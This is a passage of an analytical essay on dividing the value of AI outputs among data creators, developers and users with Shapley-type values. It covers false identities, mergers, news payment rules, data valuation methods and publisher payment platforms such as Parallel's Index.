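When the players are one analyst, one developer (OpenAI) and one newspaper (Le Monde), the analyst receives 53.3 and the other two receive 23.3 each. Le Monde's share is half of the 20 in value that requires only OpenAI and the newspaper's archive, plus a third of the 40 that requires all three players.

Now suppose two newspapers each hold the whole archive, so that either one is enough. A newspaper can earn the 20 only if OpenAI arrives before both newspapers (a third of the orders), and the 40 only if OpenAI and the analyst both arrive before them (a sixth). The newspapers' total drops from 23.3 to 13.3, or 6.7 each, and in the core it drops to zero. So when the same facts appear on many websites, credit moves from data creators to the developer and the user-worker.

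Splitting an archive has the opposite effect if the model needs all the parts. Suppose Le Monde moves its Paris coverage into a subsidiary, and the model is useless unless it has both parts. Each part now earns 16.7, so the newspaper's total rises to 33.3 although its articles are the same.

| Description of the players | Analyst | OpenAI | Newspapers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One archive | 53.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
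| Two identical archives, either one enough | 56.7 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| One archive in two parts, both necessary | 50.0 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| One archive in ten parts, all necessary | 43.3 | 5.2 | 51.5 |

With more and more necessary parts, the newspaper's total approaches 60, which is everything that depends on the archive.

### False identities

Under Shapley values, a data provider can sometimes increase its share by registering under several names. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and all three accounts are necessary, each account receives 1/3 and that provider collects 2/3. They conclude that no scheme can both pay exact Shapley values to reported identities and prevent people from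 gaining by inventing identities.

Switching to the Banzhaf value removes the gain from dividing a provider into two accounts only if the payments don't have to add up to the full value. In this example, the divided provider's two accounts receive 1/4 each, so it gains nothing. But the three accounts together receive only 3/4 of the value, and scaling the payments up to the full amount gives the divided provider 2/3 again.

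Submitting copies can also pay, depending on who else is a player. In the housing example, a second copy of the archive lowers Le Monde's share, because OpenAI then needs only one of the two. But many royalty schemes divide a fixed sum among data creators alone. If two newspapers hold the same articles and share €60, each gets €30. If one registers a second copy under another name, each of the three identical players gets €20, so that newspaper collects €40.

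Burnat and Davidson tested such tactics on an artificial classification task with eight data providers. A provider that spread its data over three accounts increased its payment by 60%, and one that also added duplicates increased it by 74%. To counter this, they group matching or nearly matching items and treat each group as one player. With this change, the provider using duplicates received 4% less than an honest one.

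Grouping similar items did nothing to stop a provider who divided its data among accounts without copying any, because the accounts had no items in common. A loose definition of similarity raised that provider's gain to 84%, because the software also merged data from unrelated providers. Stopping this kind of split requires evidence of who owns each account, such as licence records or identity checks.

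*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls splitting one player into several to gain a larger share a *shell company attack*, and shows that it can work even when the data are partly redundant. Suppose one batch of articles is worth 60, two are worth 80 and three are worth 90. The Shapley value gives 55 to a newspaper with two batches and 35 to a rival with one. If the larger newspaper registers each batch as a separate company, each of the three players receives 30, so the newspaper's total rises to 60 and the rival's share falls to 30.

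Lee and colleagues would calculate a Shapley value for every individual item and pay each owner the sum for its items. Regrouping then changes nothing, and they prove that no other method satisfies both this requirement and their version of the axioms. The larger newspaper would receive 60 however it organised itself. But the method assumes that the set of items is fixed, so it doesn't by itself stop anyone from adding copies. It also treats every item as a player, and the rival newspaper could reasonably ask why that is fairer than treating each company as one.

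### Mergers and data unions

Suppose OpenAI buys Le Monde, and the calculation treats them as one player. Of the 100 that the analyst and the merged company make together, the analyst could make 40 alone and the company 20, and they divide the remaining 40 equally. The analyst gets 60 and the merged company gets 40, which is 6.7 less than the combined total OpenAI and Le Monde received as separate players. A developer that owns its data therefore does worse than one that licenses the same data, and could recover the difference by putting the archive into a subsidiary that counts as a separate player.

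Economists call this the Harsanyi paradox. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, removes it for games like this one by letting players keep their individual chances to make proposals after they merge, which in effect weights each group by its number of members. The merged company then gets two-thirds of the remaining 40, for a total of 46.7, the same as its two parts together had before.

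Data unions face the same problem on a larger scale. An archive might contain articles by a million writers. Suppose again that the model needs a certain fraction of the articles and that any more add no value.

| Articles needed | Writers as a million players | Writers as one union |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| 90% | 50.4 | 23.3 |

Forming a union raises the writers' total if the model needs fewer than about 55% of the articles, and lowers it otherwise. When the model needs nearly all of them, each writer nearly has a veto, and a union replaces those million separate vetoes with a single one. Weighting the union by its size would avoid the loss, but the writers would then get nearly all of the 60 that depends on the archive, and OpenAI would get almost none of it. Few people would accept that split just because the archive had many authors.

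In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a different way of handling groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Owen value as a two-step process that divides the total among groups, then each group's share among its members. Like the Shapley value, it can be calculated by averaging over orders of arrival, but only over orders in which members of a group arrive consecutively. Besides the usual four axioms, it requires that interchangeable groups receive equal totals.

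The Owen value gives a group's members together what the group would get as a single player, a property that *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) discusses. If the two newspapers with identical archives form a group, they receive 23.3 together, or 11.7 each instead of 6.7. The analyst's and OpenAI's shares return to 53.3 and 23.3.

Grouping the newspapers makes sense when they actually sell through one organisation, but someone has to decide which groups exist. If the calculation instead groups the analyst with OpenAI, perhaps because the analyst works there, the analyst's share falls to 50 and OpenAI's to 20. If Le Monde has the only archive, its share rises from 23.3 to 30 because of who employs the analyst.

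### Three measures of value for one answer

People who agree on the players can still disagree about what a coalition is worth. Markus Mobius of Microsoft Research and colleagues show how much this matters for news in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*. They propose a marketplace that pays publishers when an AI system uses their reporting. The marketplace breaks articles into single facts and comments, merges those with the same meaning, and records which publishers carried each one and when.

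They compare three payment rules:

- *Equal split* divides the payment for each fact equally among all the publishers that carried it.
- *Provenance* gives the whole payment for a fact to the publisher that reported it first.
- *Completer*, which comes from research on valuing training data, rewards publishers for completing an answer that would otherwise be missing something.

Suppose an answer about Paris rents is worth €1 and contains two facts. Le Monde reported one of them first, and two other newspapers repeated it. Only a local newsletter reported the other.

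| Publisher | Equal split | Provenance | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Monde | 16.7 cents | 50 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Two newspapers that repeated its story, each | 16.7 cents | 0 | 8.3 cents |
| Newsletter | 50 cents | 50 cents | 75 cents |

All three columns are Shapley values with the same four players. For the equal split, a coalition's value is the fraction of the facts that its members can supply. For provenance, it is the fraction that they reported first. For completer, it is €1 if they can supply every fact and nothing otherwise. The newsletter gets 75 cents under completer because it earns the full €1 whenever at least one of the other three comes before it, which happens in three-quarters of the possible orders of arrival.

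Choosing a value function means deciding what the marketplace is for. The provenance value function assigns no value to a repeated story, even when the original is unavailable. Mobius and colleagues admit that this is false if taken literally, since a reader could learn the fact from the repeat. They describe the choice between rewarding availability and rewarding priority as normative, and the axioms don't determine it.

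The rules were tested on answers to 1,974 search queries about the conflict between Iran and the United States, all from one hour on June 28, 2026. The answers drew on a collection of articles from 1,375 publishers, 137 of them classified as premium, meaning established outlets with large reporting operations.

| Result | Equal split | Provenance | Completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium publishers' share | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% | 49.6% |
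| Share of the 50 highest-paid publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Contributing publishers that earn nothing | 0% | 34.6% | 12.3% |

Premium publishers receive nearly the same total under provenance and completer, but it is divided very differently among them. One premium outlet received 0.62% of the money under the equal split, 4.70% under provenance and 0.66% under completer. Its share was apparently highest under provenance because it often broke stories that many others then carried. The equal split favours opinion over reporting because it divides payments for news among many more publishers. On average, 35 publishers carried each news story that the answers cited, but fewer than 6 carried each comment piece.

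The choice of players mattered more than the choice of rule. The main results count every publisher in the collection that carried a fact. When only publishers whose articles the search engine had retrieved for a given answer were counted, 86% of cited facts and comments seemed to have just one source, and all the rules gave premium publishers about 54%. Under the equal split, this narrower count raised the premium share by 12 percentage points, while switching from the equal split to provenance raised it by 5 to 8 points. Having articles instead of publishers arrive in random order raised it by about 3 points, because outlets that publish the same fact in several articles then have more chances to arrive first.

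Provenance depends on publication times, which are often missing or incomplete. Only a third of the premium publishers' pages had an exact time. One specialised website rose from 95th place under the equal split to 4th under provenance, and Mobius and colleagues attribute this to the way its timestamps sort, not to its reporting. Publication times also don't show who found a story first, so a newspaper that spends a week confirming a story can lose the whole payment to one that publishes an hour earlier.

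Mobius and colleagues reject completer as a practical policy. Under completer, publishers that were the only source of some part of an answer collected 66% of the money, and a publisher could make itself look like the only source by wording a common fact so oddly that the software failed to match it. This is a sensible reason to reject the rule, even though completer satisfies the axioms as well as the others do.

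### Prices, model scores and skill

In *Whose Data, Whose Value?*, Aileen Nielsen argued earlier that the measure matters, using older kinds of data and mostly simple comparisons. Nielsen looks at three measures: what buyers will pay for data, what holders will accept for it, and how much it improves a model's performance.

Personal data can be valued by what brokers charge for it or by what people would accept for it. The data broker AmeriList charged $85 for contacts of gun owners and $65 for the same number of contacts of affluent seniors. When researchers asked people what they would accept for their own Facebook data, the answers ranged from under $250 to $10,000 or more, and women, Black participants and people on low incomes tended to ask for less. Paying people what they would accept would therefore give these groups less for equally useful data.

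Measuring value by model performance changes the shares again, and the result depends on the task. In a study of taxi records that Nielsen discusses, each of Chicago's 15 largest companies had enough data to predict demand across the city with more than 96% accuracy, while all the companies' data together reached just over 98%. For predictions about individual districts, some companies' records were worth orders of magnitude more than others', and some made the predictions worse. The same company's records could therefore be nearly redundant for one buyer and essential for another.

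Nielsen also asks how much of a result comes from the people who build the model. She examined contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model from the same data. In one contest with $100,000 in prizes, the most common score was about 0.7 and the best about 0.8, which she takes as evidence that skill mattered. In two others, the winning scores fell in the same range as the most common ones, which suggests to her that the data accounted for nearly all of the result.

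That second inference is a doubtful guide to shares. Similar scores show that replacing one competent team with another would change little, but a Shapley calculation also depends on what the data would be worth with no team at all, which the scores don't show. A better starting point is the comparison Nielsen suggests in a footnote, between the entries and a trivial model that, for example, always predicts the most common result.

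### Equal revenue, unequal pay

Payments can vary even after everyone has agreed on the players and the measure. *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury, 2026) considers a platform that sells the use of datasets and pays sellers according to the revenue their data bring in. If several datasets are equally good, the platform can earn the same total revenue in many ways.

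Suppose 100 clients would each pay €10 for a platform's housing forecast based on either of two newspaper archives, one of them Le Monde's. The platform earns €1,000 whichever archive it uses. If it always uses Le Monde's, Le Monde is credited with all the revenue and the other newspaper earns nothing. If it alternates, each newspaper is credited with €500. A Shapley calculation based on the archives actually used could give either result, so the newspapers' shares depend on a choice the platform might make for no reason.

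Joseph and colleagues would guarantee each seller a minimum payment and have the platform maximise its revenue subject to those guarantees. Finding the exact solution is computationally intractable in general. When datasets have diminishing returns, the researchers can quickly find an approximate solution, but it may fall short of both the minimum payments and the best possible revenue by a factor that grows slowly with the number of sellers. Someone also has to choose the minimum payments, because they can't be derived from the revenue figures.

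### Who should set the terms

Any party that can calculate its share in advance will prefer the description that gives it the largest one. Le Monde would like its archive to count as many necessary parts, while OpenAI would like every newspaper with similar stories to count as a substitute. Most established newspapers would choose provenance over the equal split, but the third of publishers who would be paid nothing under provenance would not.

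Wührl and colleagues argue that creators, users and intermediary companies should negotiate terms separately for each kind of use. A novelist may allow training only for money, while a scientist may be content with citations. Programmers may care whether a model copies the way they solved a problem, and novelists may care whether it copies their style. No single unit or measure fits every case. The parties would also agree on how to monitor the results and when to renegotiate.

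Wührl and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness of this proposal is unequal bargaining power. They mention Stack Overflow users who began deleting their old answers in protest at a data deal and were banned from the site. A large developer could present its preferred value function as a technical detail, and a freelance journalist would struggle to see that this choice had halved their payment. Wührl and colleagues therefore think negotiation needs support from regulation and collective action.

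A fixed public standard would make the terms visible and apply them to everyone. Mobius and colleagues argue for a shared record in which publishers could check who published each fact and when, so that contracts could refer to it. Several of these researchers work for Microsoft, which announced its own marketplace for publishers in February 2026. Publishers would have good reason to want an independent body, rather than a buyer of news, to run the record, and the proposal leaves room for that. But a flawed rule about timestamps would misdirect payments across the whole industry, and a rule written for news would make little sense for novels.

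Common rules are easiest to justify for the list of players. A single buyer can't easily demand the ownership records needed to detect false identities, and without common rules a publisher could count as one company in one contract and ten in another. The measure of value is better suited to negotiation within each industry, because it depends on what that industry wants to reward. Publishers could reasonably decide to pay whoever publishes first, but the small outlets that would earn nothing under that rule also need a vote on it.

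## Whether the contribution of data can be measured

Even when publishers and a developer agree on who the players are and what counts as value, someone still has to measure the value of each coalition of datasets. For training data, the direct way is to train a model on that coalition's data alone and test it. With *n* sources there are 2^*n* coalitions, counting the empty one, so each additional source doubles the number of models. The royalty scheme for generated pictures needed 16 models for four sets of paintings. Twenty sources would require about a million models, and the 1,375 publishers in the study of news about Iran would require a number of models that is 414 digits long.

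### Sampling the orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which data sources could be added, so researchers can estimate it from a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, they add the sources one at a time, retrain the model after each addition and credit each source with the resulting improvement. They then average each source's credits across the orders.

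The estimate is right on average but can be far off when the sample contains only a few orders. In the example of the analyst, OpenAI and Le Monde, suppose the sample consists of two orders: analyst, Le Monde, OpenAI; and OpenAI, Le Monde, analyst. The average credit is 60 for the analyst, 30 for OpenAI and 10 for Le Monde, although the correct values are 53.3, 23.3 and 23.3. The estimates still add up to 100, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

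A precise estimate requires many orders because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. After 100 orders, the typical error in Le Monde's value would be about 2.7. Reducing it to 0.27 would take 10,000 orders.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used this kind of sampling to value training data and called the result Data Shapley. Later additions usually improve a model less, so to save computation they stopped adding items in each ordering once the model performed almost as well as one trained on all the data, and credited the remaining items in that ordering with zero. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 items, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.98 or higher.

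Their experiments used models that are very small by current standards, but the results explain why the method caught on. In one test, they deliberately mislabelled 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam filter's training data, then inspected the messages, starting with those of lowest value. The mislabelled ones turned up early, as they did in two similar tests with images. Ranking items by removal losses worked reasonably well for one of the three models, but no better than random inspection for the other two.

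They also calculated the value of 1,000 people's health records for predicting breast cancer, and of another 1,000 people's for predicting skin cancer. Removing records starting with the most valuable made the predictions worse, while starting with the least valuable made them better. In another test, they collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions through Google's image search. Deleting the pictures with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised the model's accuracy on expert images from 29.6% to 37.8%.

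However, the values depended heavily on the type of model. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers, using three standard types of model. They compared how each type ranked the centres using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged about 0.52 for one pair of model types and only 0.32 for another. For one cancer, the correlation between two of the model types was −0.17, so centres that looked valuable with one tended to look slightly worse than average with the other.

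Some of the values would also be a troubling basis for pay. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value, possibly because its diagnosed and healthy patients were of similar ages, while age was the strongest predictor elsewhere. In data on hospital readmissions, racial minorities had lower values than other patients. A hospital could use these results to decide which records to collect next, but paying minority patients less for the same information would be hard to justify. Ghorbani and Zou "do not propose that people should be exactly compensated by their value", and point out that their method does not account for considerations such as privacy.

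### Valuing data during one training run

Retraining a large language model even a hundred times is not feasible. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by calculating Shapley values while the developer trains the model once.

Training proceeds in many small steps, each using a batch of texts. For each text, there is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that text would change if each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) increased slightly. The software moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Because each step is small, its effect on the model's error on some other text, the test text, is close to the sum of the separate effects of the texts in the batch:

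credit for a training text = step size × (its gradient · the test text's gradient)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the test text's gradient is (2, 1) and the step size is 0.01. An article with gradient (1, 1) gets a credit of 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03, because it pushed the model in a direction that reduced the error on the test text. An article with gradient (−1, 1) gets −0.01. When effects add up, an article makes the same difference in whatever order the articles arrive, so its credit is its Shapley value and no subsets need testing. An article's total credit is the sum of its credits from all the steps.

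A more elaborate version corrects for interactions between texts in the same batch, which reduces the credit given to a text with many near-copies. The simple version estimated the change in error at each step to within 10%, and the elaborate version to within 4%. These figures are for single steps, so they don't show how closely the totals would match the results of retraining. The simple version added almost nothing to the training time, and the elaborate one roughly doubled it.

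Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that took about four days to train on one chip. Commercial models are much larger. But the method adds little computation to training, which is encouraging because the added amount grows with the computation used for training and not with the number of possible coalitions.

In their most striking experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase training texts to varying degrees and used the paraphrases as test texts. They then checked where each original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. For comparison, they used simple word matching and an *influence function*, which estimates from the finished model how much the error on a test text would change if one training text had been left out of training.

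| Test text | Single-run Shapley value | Influence function | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical to the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

*Average rank of the original training text, using the elaborate version of the single-run method.*

In one example of the last kind, the original was a Wikipedia article about a musician and the test text was a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The two shared almost no wording, yet originals of this kind ranked in the top 0.05% on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data can deserve compensation even when a model's output doesn't resemble it.

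The experiment counts against the idea that a source contributes to a model's output only when the output copies it. But a text can rank high and still contribute very little. If credit were spread thinly over all 320,000 texts, the text ranked 142nd might account for a few thousandths of a percent of the improvement. The experiment also did not check the ranking by training a model without the article.

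The contributions measured by this method also changed during training. For a mathematical test text, general web pages helped during the first few steps, probably by teaching the model basic grammar and common knowledge. Their contribution then turned negative and settled near zero, while scientific papers came to contribute the most. About 16% of the texts in one training set had negative values overall. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model without these texts, it needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same error.

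Methods based on retraining estimate how much data contribute on average to models trained in a certain way, whereas the single-run method estimates their contribution to the one model the developer actually produced. The single-run method suits a publisher who wants a share of what OpenAI earns from a specific model. However, its estimates also depend on chance details of that run, such as whether an article came up early or late in training.

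The method also compares coalitions in an unusual way. At each step, it compares the effects of using different parts of the batch, but it always starts from a model that has already learned from everything before that step. In the earlier example, a coalition without Le Monde means a model that never had access to the newspaper's articles, and the method never evaluates such a model. The developer must also choose the test texts before training, or save intermediate versions of the model and approximate the values later. Neither is a natural way to value an answer that an analyst asks for a year after training.

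### Random noise and the Banzhaf value

Software usually sets a model's initial parameters at random and shuffles its training data, so two models trained on the same articles will differ slightly. These differences can change who appears to have contributed more.

Suppose models trained on newspaper A's archive score 60 on average, models trained on newspaper B's score 58, and models trained on both score 80. The Shapley values are 41 for A and 39 for B. If an unlucky run gives A's model 58 and a lucky one gives B's model 61, the values become 38.5 and 41.5, and B ranks first although neither archive has changed. The problem is much worse for single articles, which may affect a model far less than reshuffling the data would.

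In 2023, Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed that data valuation should use the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every coalition of the other datasets. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each coalition size. The empty coalition is the only one of its size, so with ten datasets, the result of training on a dataset alone has a weight of 1/10 in its Shapley value but only 1/512 in its Banzhaf value. A single bad run can therefore distort the Shapley value much more. If every model's score had an independent random error of 1 point, the error would be about 0.22 points in each Shapley value and 0.06 in each Banzhaf value.

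Wang and Jia proved that, among the family of averages that includes the Shapley and Banzhaf values, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before it reverses the order of two clearly different items. This is a good reason to use it for ranking but a weaker reason to use it for pay, since a royalty scheme would still have to scale the values to match the total it pays out.

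Averaging several training runs for each coalition would also reduce the noise, but it would take several times as much computation, and the average would not describe the particular model the developer sells. If Le Monde contributed more than a rival to that model but less to most others OpenAI could have trained, it isn't obvious which result should determine its pay.

### Many small providers

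Measurement also gets harder because each provider's value shrinks as others join. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, work out how fast. They keep one provider's dataset fixed and add more providers drawn at random from the same population. With *I* providers in total, the fixed provider's Shapley value is approximately

(its amount of data ÷ the average amount) × *c* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*I* − 1)) ÷ *I*

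The number *c* measures how far the provider's data differ from typical data in a direction that improves the result. For a provider of average size with *c* equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Number of providers | Approximate Shapley value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 0.00098 |

An error of 0.01 would hardly matter with ten providers, but with 1,000 it would be larger than the value being estimated. To keep the relative error small, the number of sampled orders has to grow faster than *I*² ÷ (log *I*)², where *I* is the number of providers. This expression is about 21,000 for 1,000 providers and 1.2 million for 10,000. Sampling did better than this cautious bound predicts in a simulation with up to 3,500 providers.

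The formula is awkward to use for payment because *c*, weighted by the amount of data, averages zero across the population. If some providers have a positive *c*, others must have a negative one. *c* mainly measures whether a provider improves the mixture. A newspaper whose articles closely resemble everyone else's has a *c* near zero, and its value shrinks even faster than the table shows.

These results come from mathematics and artificial data. They assume that the value of a collection depends only on its mix of content, so doubling every dataset without changing the mix would add nothing. This describes language models poorly, since they generally improve with more text, and Tamine and colleagues accept that their assumptions don't cover complex training procedures. The general difficulty probably remains, though, because dividing any fixed total among enough people leaves amounts smaller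 than the error in measuring them.

### Cheaper stand-ins for retraining

Another approach is to train a second model to predict Shapley values. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. It trains many versions of a classifier on different subsets of the data, then uses the results to train an explainer that estimates each training item's Shapley value for any new picture. The heavy computation happens only once, so a service could in principle calculate a separate payment for each prediction it sells. But the explainer still has to learn from enough subsets, and classifying images takes far less computation than writing text.

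Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, aim to price text for language models, but they measure its effect on a much simpler model, a logistic regression that sorts texts into two categories. In their small preliminary study, the effect of removing a source from this simpler model's training data was a better guide to the source's usefulness than its word count. But they defined usefulness by the same model's performance, so, as they acknowledge, the result shows only that the method is consistent with itself. Influence estimates did badly, and in several subject areas they tended to rank the more useful sources lower.

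Their pricing formula shows how easily a ranking can turn into an arbitrary sum:

price = base price per token × number of tokens × (1 + *β* × score)

The score combines four measures, each rescaled so that the worst source gets 0 and the best gets 1. If two archives are almost equally useful but one is very slightly ahead on all four measures, that one scores 1 and the other scores 0. The higher-scoring archive then earns twice as much per token if *β* is 1 and four times as much if *β* is 3, but the measurements don't determine which value of *β* to use.

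### Documents a model reads while answering

Documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question are much easier to value, because a developer can leave one out and ask again without retraining the model.

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) tried this with Amazon product reviews. They wrote two questions about each of 24 products, such as how good a wireless controller is. For each question, their system retrieved the eight most relevant reviews and GPT-4o summarised them. GPT-4o also scored each summary from 0 to 10 for how well it covered the relevant information, and the researchers averaged four scores per summary to reduce random variation.

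Eight reviews form 255 non-empty subsets. Each subset needed one summary and four scores, so a single question took 1,275 requests to the model and cost about $1.30. The values for the controller ranged from 1.83, for a review comparing the controller with a bad one from eBay, to 0.17, for a review that mostly praised the fast delivery.

Grouping reviews with similar meanings reduces the number of summaries needed. Each group is treated as one player, and its value is divided equally among its members. With six groups, the calculation takes 63 summaries instead of 255. Two reviews that praised the controller's low price without giving details had exact values of 0.59 and 0.53, and grouping gave them 0.58 each.

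| Method | Average error | Average percentage error | Cost compared with exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.33 | 158% | 0 |
| Split by relevance to the question | 0.34 | 32% | 0 |
| Very broad groups | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
| Narrower groups | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |
| Very narrow groups | 0.04 | 7% | 77% |

With the same amount of computation, grouping was more accurate than random sampling, especially when the researchers could test only a few subsets. Much of the 158% error for an equal split probably comes from reviews with very small values. In the controller example, an equal split would give each review about 1.13, which is nearly seven times what the delivery review should get but only 38% less than the best review should get. Measured in points instead of percentages, the equal split was about as accurate as the split by relevance.

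Accuracy here also means agreement with one fixed set of GPT-4o summaries and scores. Both vary between attempts, so repeating the whole exercise would produce somewhat different "exact" values. A high coverage score doesn't show that a shopper found the summary useful, although a platform could use shoppers' ratings instead.

The cost is a serious obstacle for a large service. Ye and Yoganarasimhan put the search company Perplexity's volume at 400 million questions a month, which would cost $520 million a month to value at $1.30 each. Using a much cheaper model would reduce this to about $8.3 million a month, roughly Perplexity's revenue in March 2025. Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest valuing a random sample of questions and using the results to set payments for the rest.

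Sampling would work well for a newspaper whose articles appear in millions of answers. But suppose the service values 10,000 of its 400 million questions, and a local newsletter contributes to 1,000 answers a month. In about 97% of months, the sample will include none of those answers and the newsletter will earn nothing. When the sample does include one, the newsletter will receive more than three years' worth of payments at once. The payments are fair on average, but a small publisher can't easily pay its staff from such irregular income.

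Retrieval values also leave out what the model learned in training. If OpenAI trained a model on Le Monde's reporting, the model may already have learned much of what a retrieved article contains, so removing the article will make little difference to the model's answer. A newspaper that contributed more to training might therefore earn less from retrieval.

### Parallel's Index

Parallel Web Systems, founded by the former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, sells web access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as legal or financial research. In May 2026, it launched Index, a platform meant to pay the owners of the websites those agents use. According to Fortune, the first partners included The Atlantic, the data provider PitchBook and several independent newsletters. Fortune is also a member, so it has an interest in the platform's success.

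Parallel (2026) states in its launch announcement that it calculates compensation by estimating each source's Shapley value when an agent does its work. Sources earn more if they are unique, hard to replace or used in valuable work. Site owners can enter a web address to see which questions the site helps answer, how often agents refer to it and how unusual its contribution is.

This is much more than most publishers learn from a flat licence fee. But the announcement doesn't explain how Parallel estimates the Shapley value, how it scores an agent's work, or how large the errors are. It also doesn't give payment rates or describe any independent check. Parallel's agents may consult hundreds of pages for one task, so an exact calculation is impossible, and the estimates could depend heavily on which approximation Parallel uses.

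It is also unclear what sum Parallel divides. The announcement ties pay to the value of the agent's work, while Fortune, in disclosing its own membership, describes the arrangement as a share of advertising revenue. An accurate estimate that a newspaper contributed 5% of an answer would be of little use to the newspaper unless it knew the sum being divided.

Fortune reported at launch that Parallel "intends to pay" participating publishers by this method. Agrawal said the uncertainty of the estimates was part of the reason Parallel started with a tool that shows publishers how agents use their work. Parallel planned to let any publisher join without negotiating and to open Index to other companies' agents, but gave no dates. It is unclear how much Parallel has paid since then, or to whom.

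Google has started something similar on a larger scale. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports, citing people familiar with the tests, that the payments depend on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, reports that small and midsize sites receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, while one early participant receives more than $1 million a year. The gap could reflect differences in contribution, the size of the sites or better terms for an early partner, and publishers can't tell which without seeing the calculation.

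Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that search companies hide how they choose sources partly to stop publishers from writing pages to exploit the system. Parallel's customers, such as the legal AI company Harvey, would presumably also object if publishers could read their research. An independent auditor bound by confidentiality could avoid both problems by rerunning a sample of answers with particular sources removed.

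### Useful rankings and defensible payments

A developer can use a rough ranking of texts because it can test the resulting model. When Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 16% of texts, the new model learned faster. They had probably discarded some useful texts by mistake, but this did little harm. If the same ranking determined pay, each mistake would cost a writer money, and no improvement in the model would make up for that loss.

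A method can also rank contributors correctly and still get their payments badly wrong. Suppose three newspapers contribute 50, 30 and 20, and a method estimates 90, 6 and 4. The order is right, so the estimates would help a developer choose which licence to renew first, but payments based on them would give the second newspaper a fifth of what it should receive. Most of the evidence for methods of valuing training data concerns rankings, or the effects of adding and removing data, so it can't rule out errors like this.

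For retrieved documents, the errors in the amounts can at least be measured, but the calculation may cost more than the payment. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) puts the lowest prices for AI access to web pages at about a tenth of a cent a page, so eight pages would earn $0.008. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's exact calculation for eight reviews cost more than 160 times that amount, and even their cheaper model would cost about two and a half times that amount. At such prices, a payment scheme would therefore have to rely on samples, broad groups of sources or a simple rule.

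A newspaper might reasonably prefer a formula with a 12% average error to a flat fee that ignores its contribution. But the payments would be defensible only if the parties agreed on the method before knowing who benefits from it, and if publishers could have disputed results checked. For retrieved documents, an auditor can do this for a few dollars by running the question again. For training data, the most direct check is to retrain the model without the publisher's work, which few publishers could afford to demand.

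## How much of an AI-assisted result is due to the person using the model

Measuring what a worker using a model adds seems easier than measuring what a newspaper adds, because it doesn't require retraining the model. A researcher can give the same task to the person alone, the model alone and the two together, then compare the results.

For the housing report, we can treat OpenAI and Le Monde as a single AI system, as in the merger example. The analyst then adds 40 when working alone and 80 when joining the system, which averages to a Shapley value of 60.

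### The same analyst with better models

Now let the system improve while the analyst works exactly as before. The figures for the later systems are invented:

| AI system | Analyst alone | System alone | Together | Analyst adds to the system | Analyst's Shapley value | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60% |
| Better | 40 | 70 | 120 | 50 | 45 | 37.5% |
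| Better still | 40 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 20 | 15.4% |

The analyst's share falls by three-quarters even though the analyst is equally skilled and careful in every row. These comparisons measure what a person adds to a particular model, not how well the person worked, so a share calculated in March may be wrong by October if the model has changed.

The two usual measures also give different results in the last row. Removing the analyst would not reduce the report's value, but the analyst's Shapley value is still 20, because the analyst could have made something useful without the system. A client who could get the same report without the analyst would see little reason to pay that 20.

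A person can make the result worse than the AI would have produced alone. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that tested people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat that standard when the people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Combining the two also worked better for creating something than for making a decision. The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than current ones, so the averages are out of date, but the pattern suggests that people will find it harder to add value as models overtake them.

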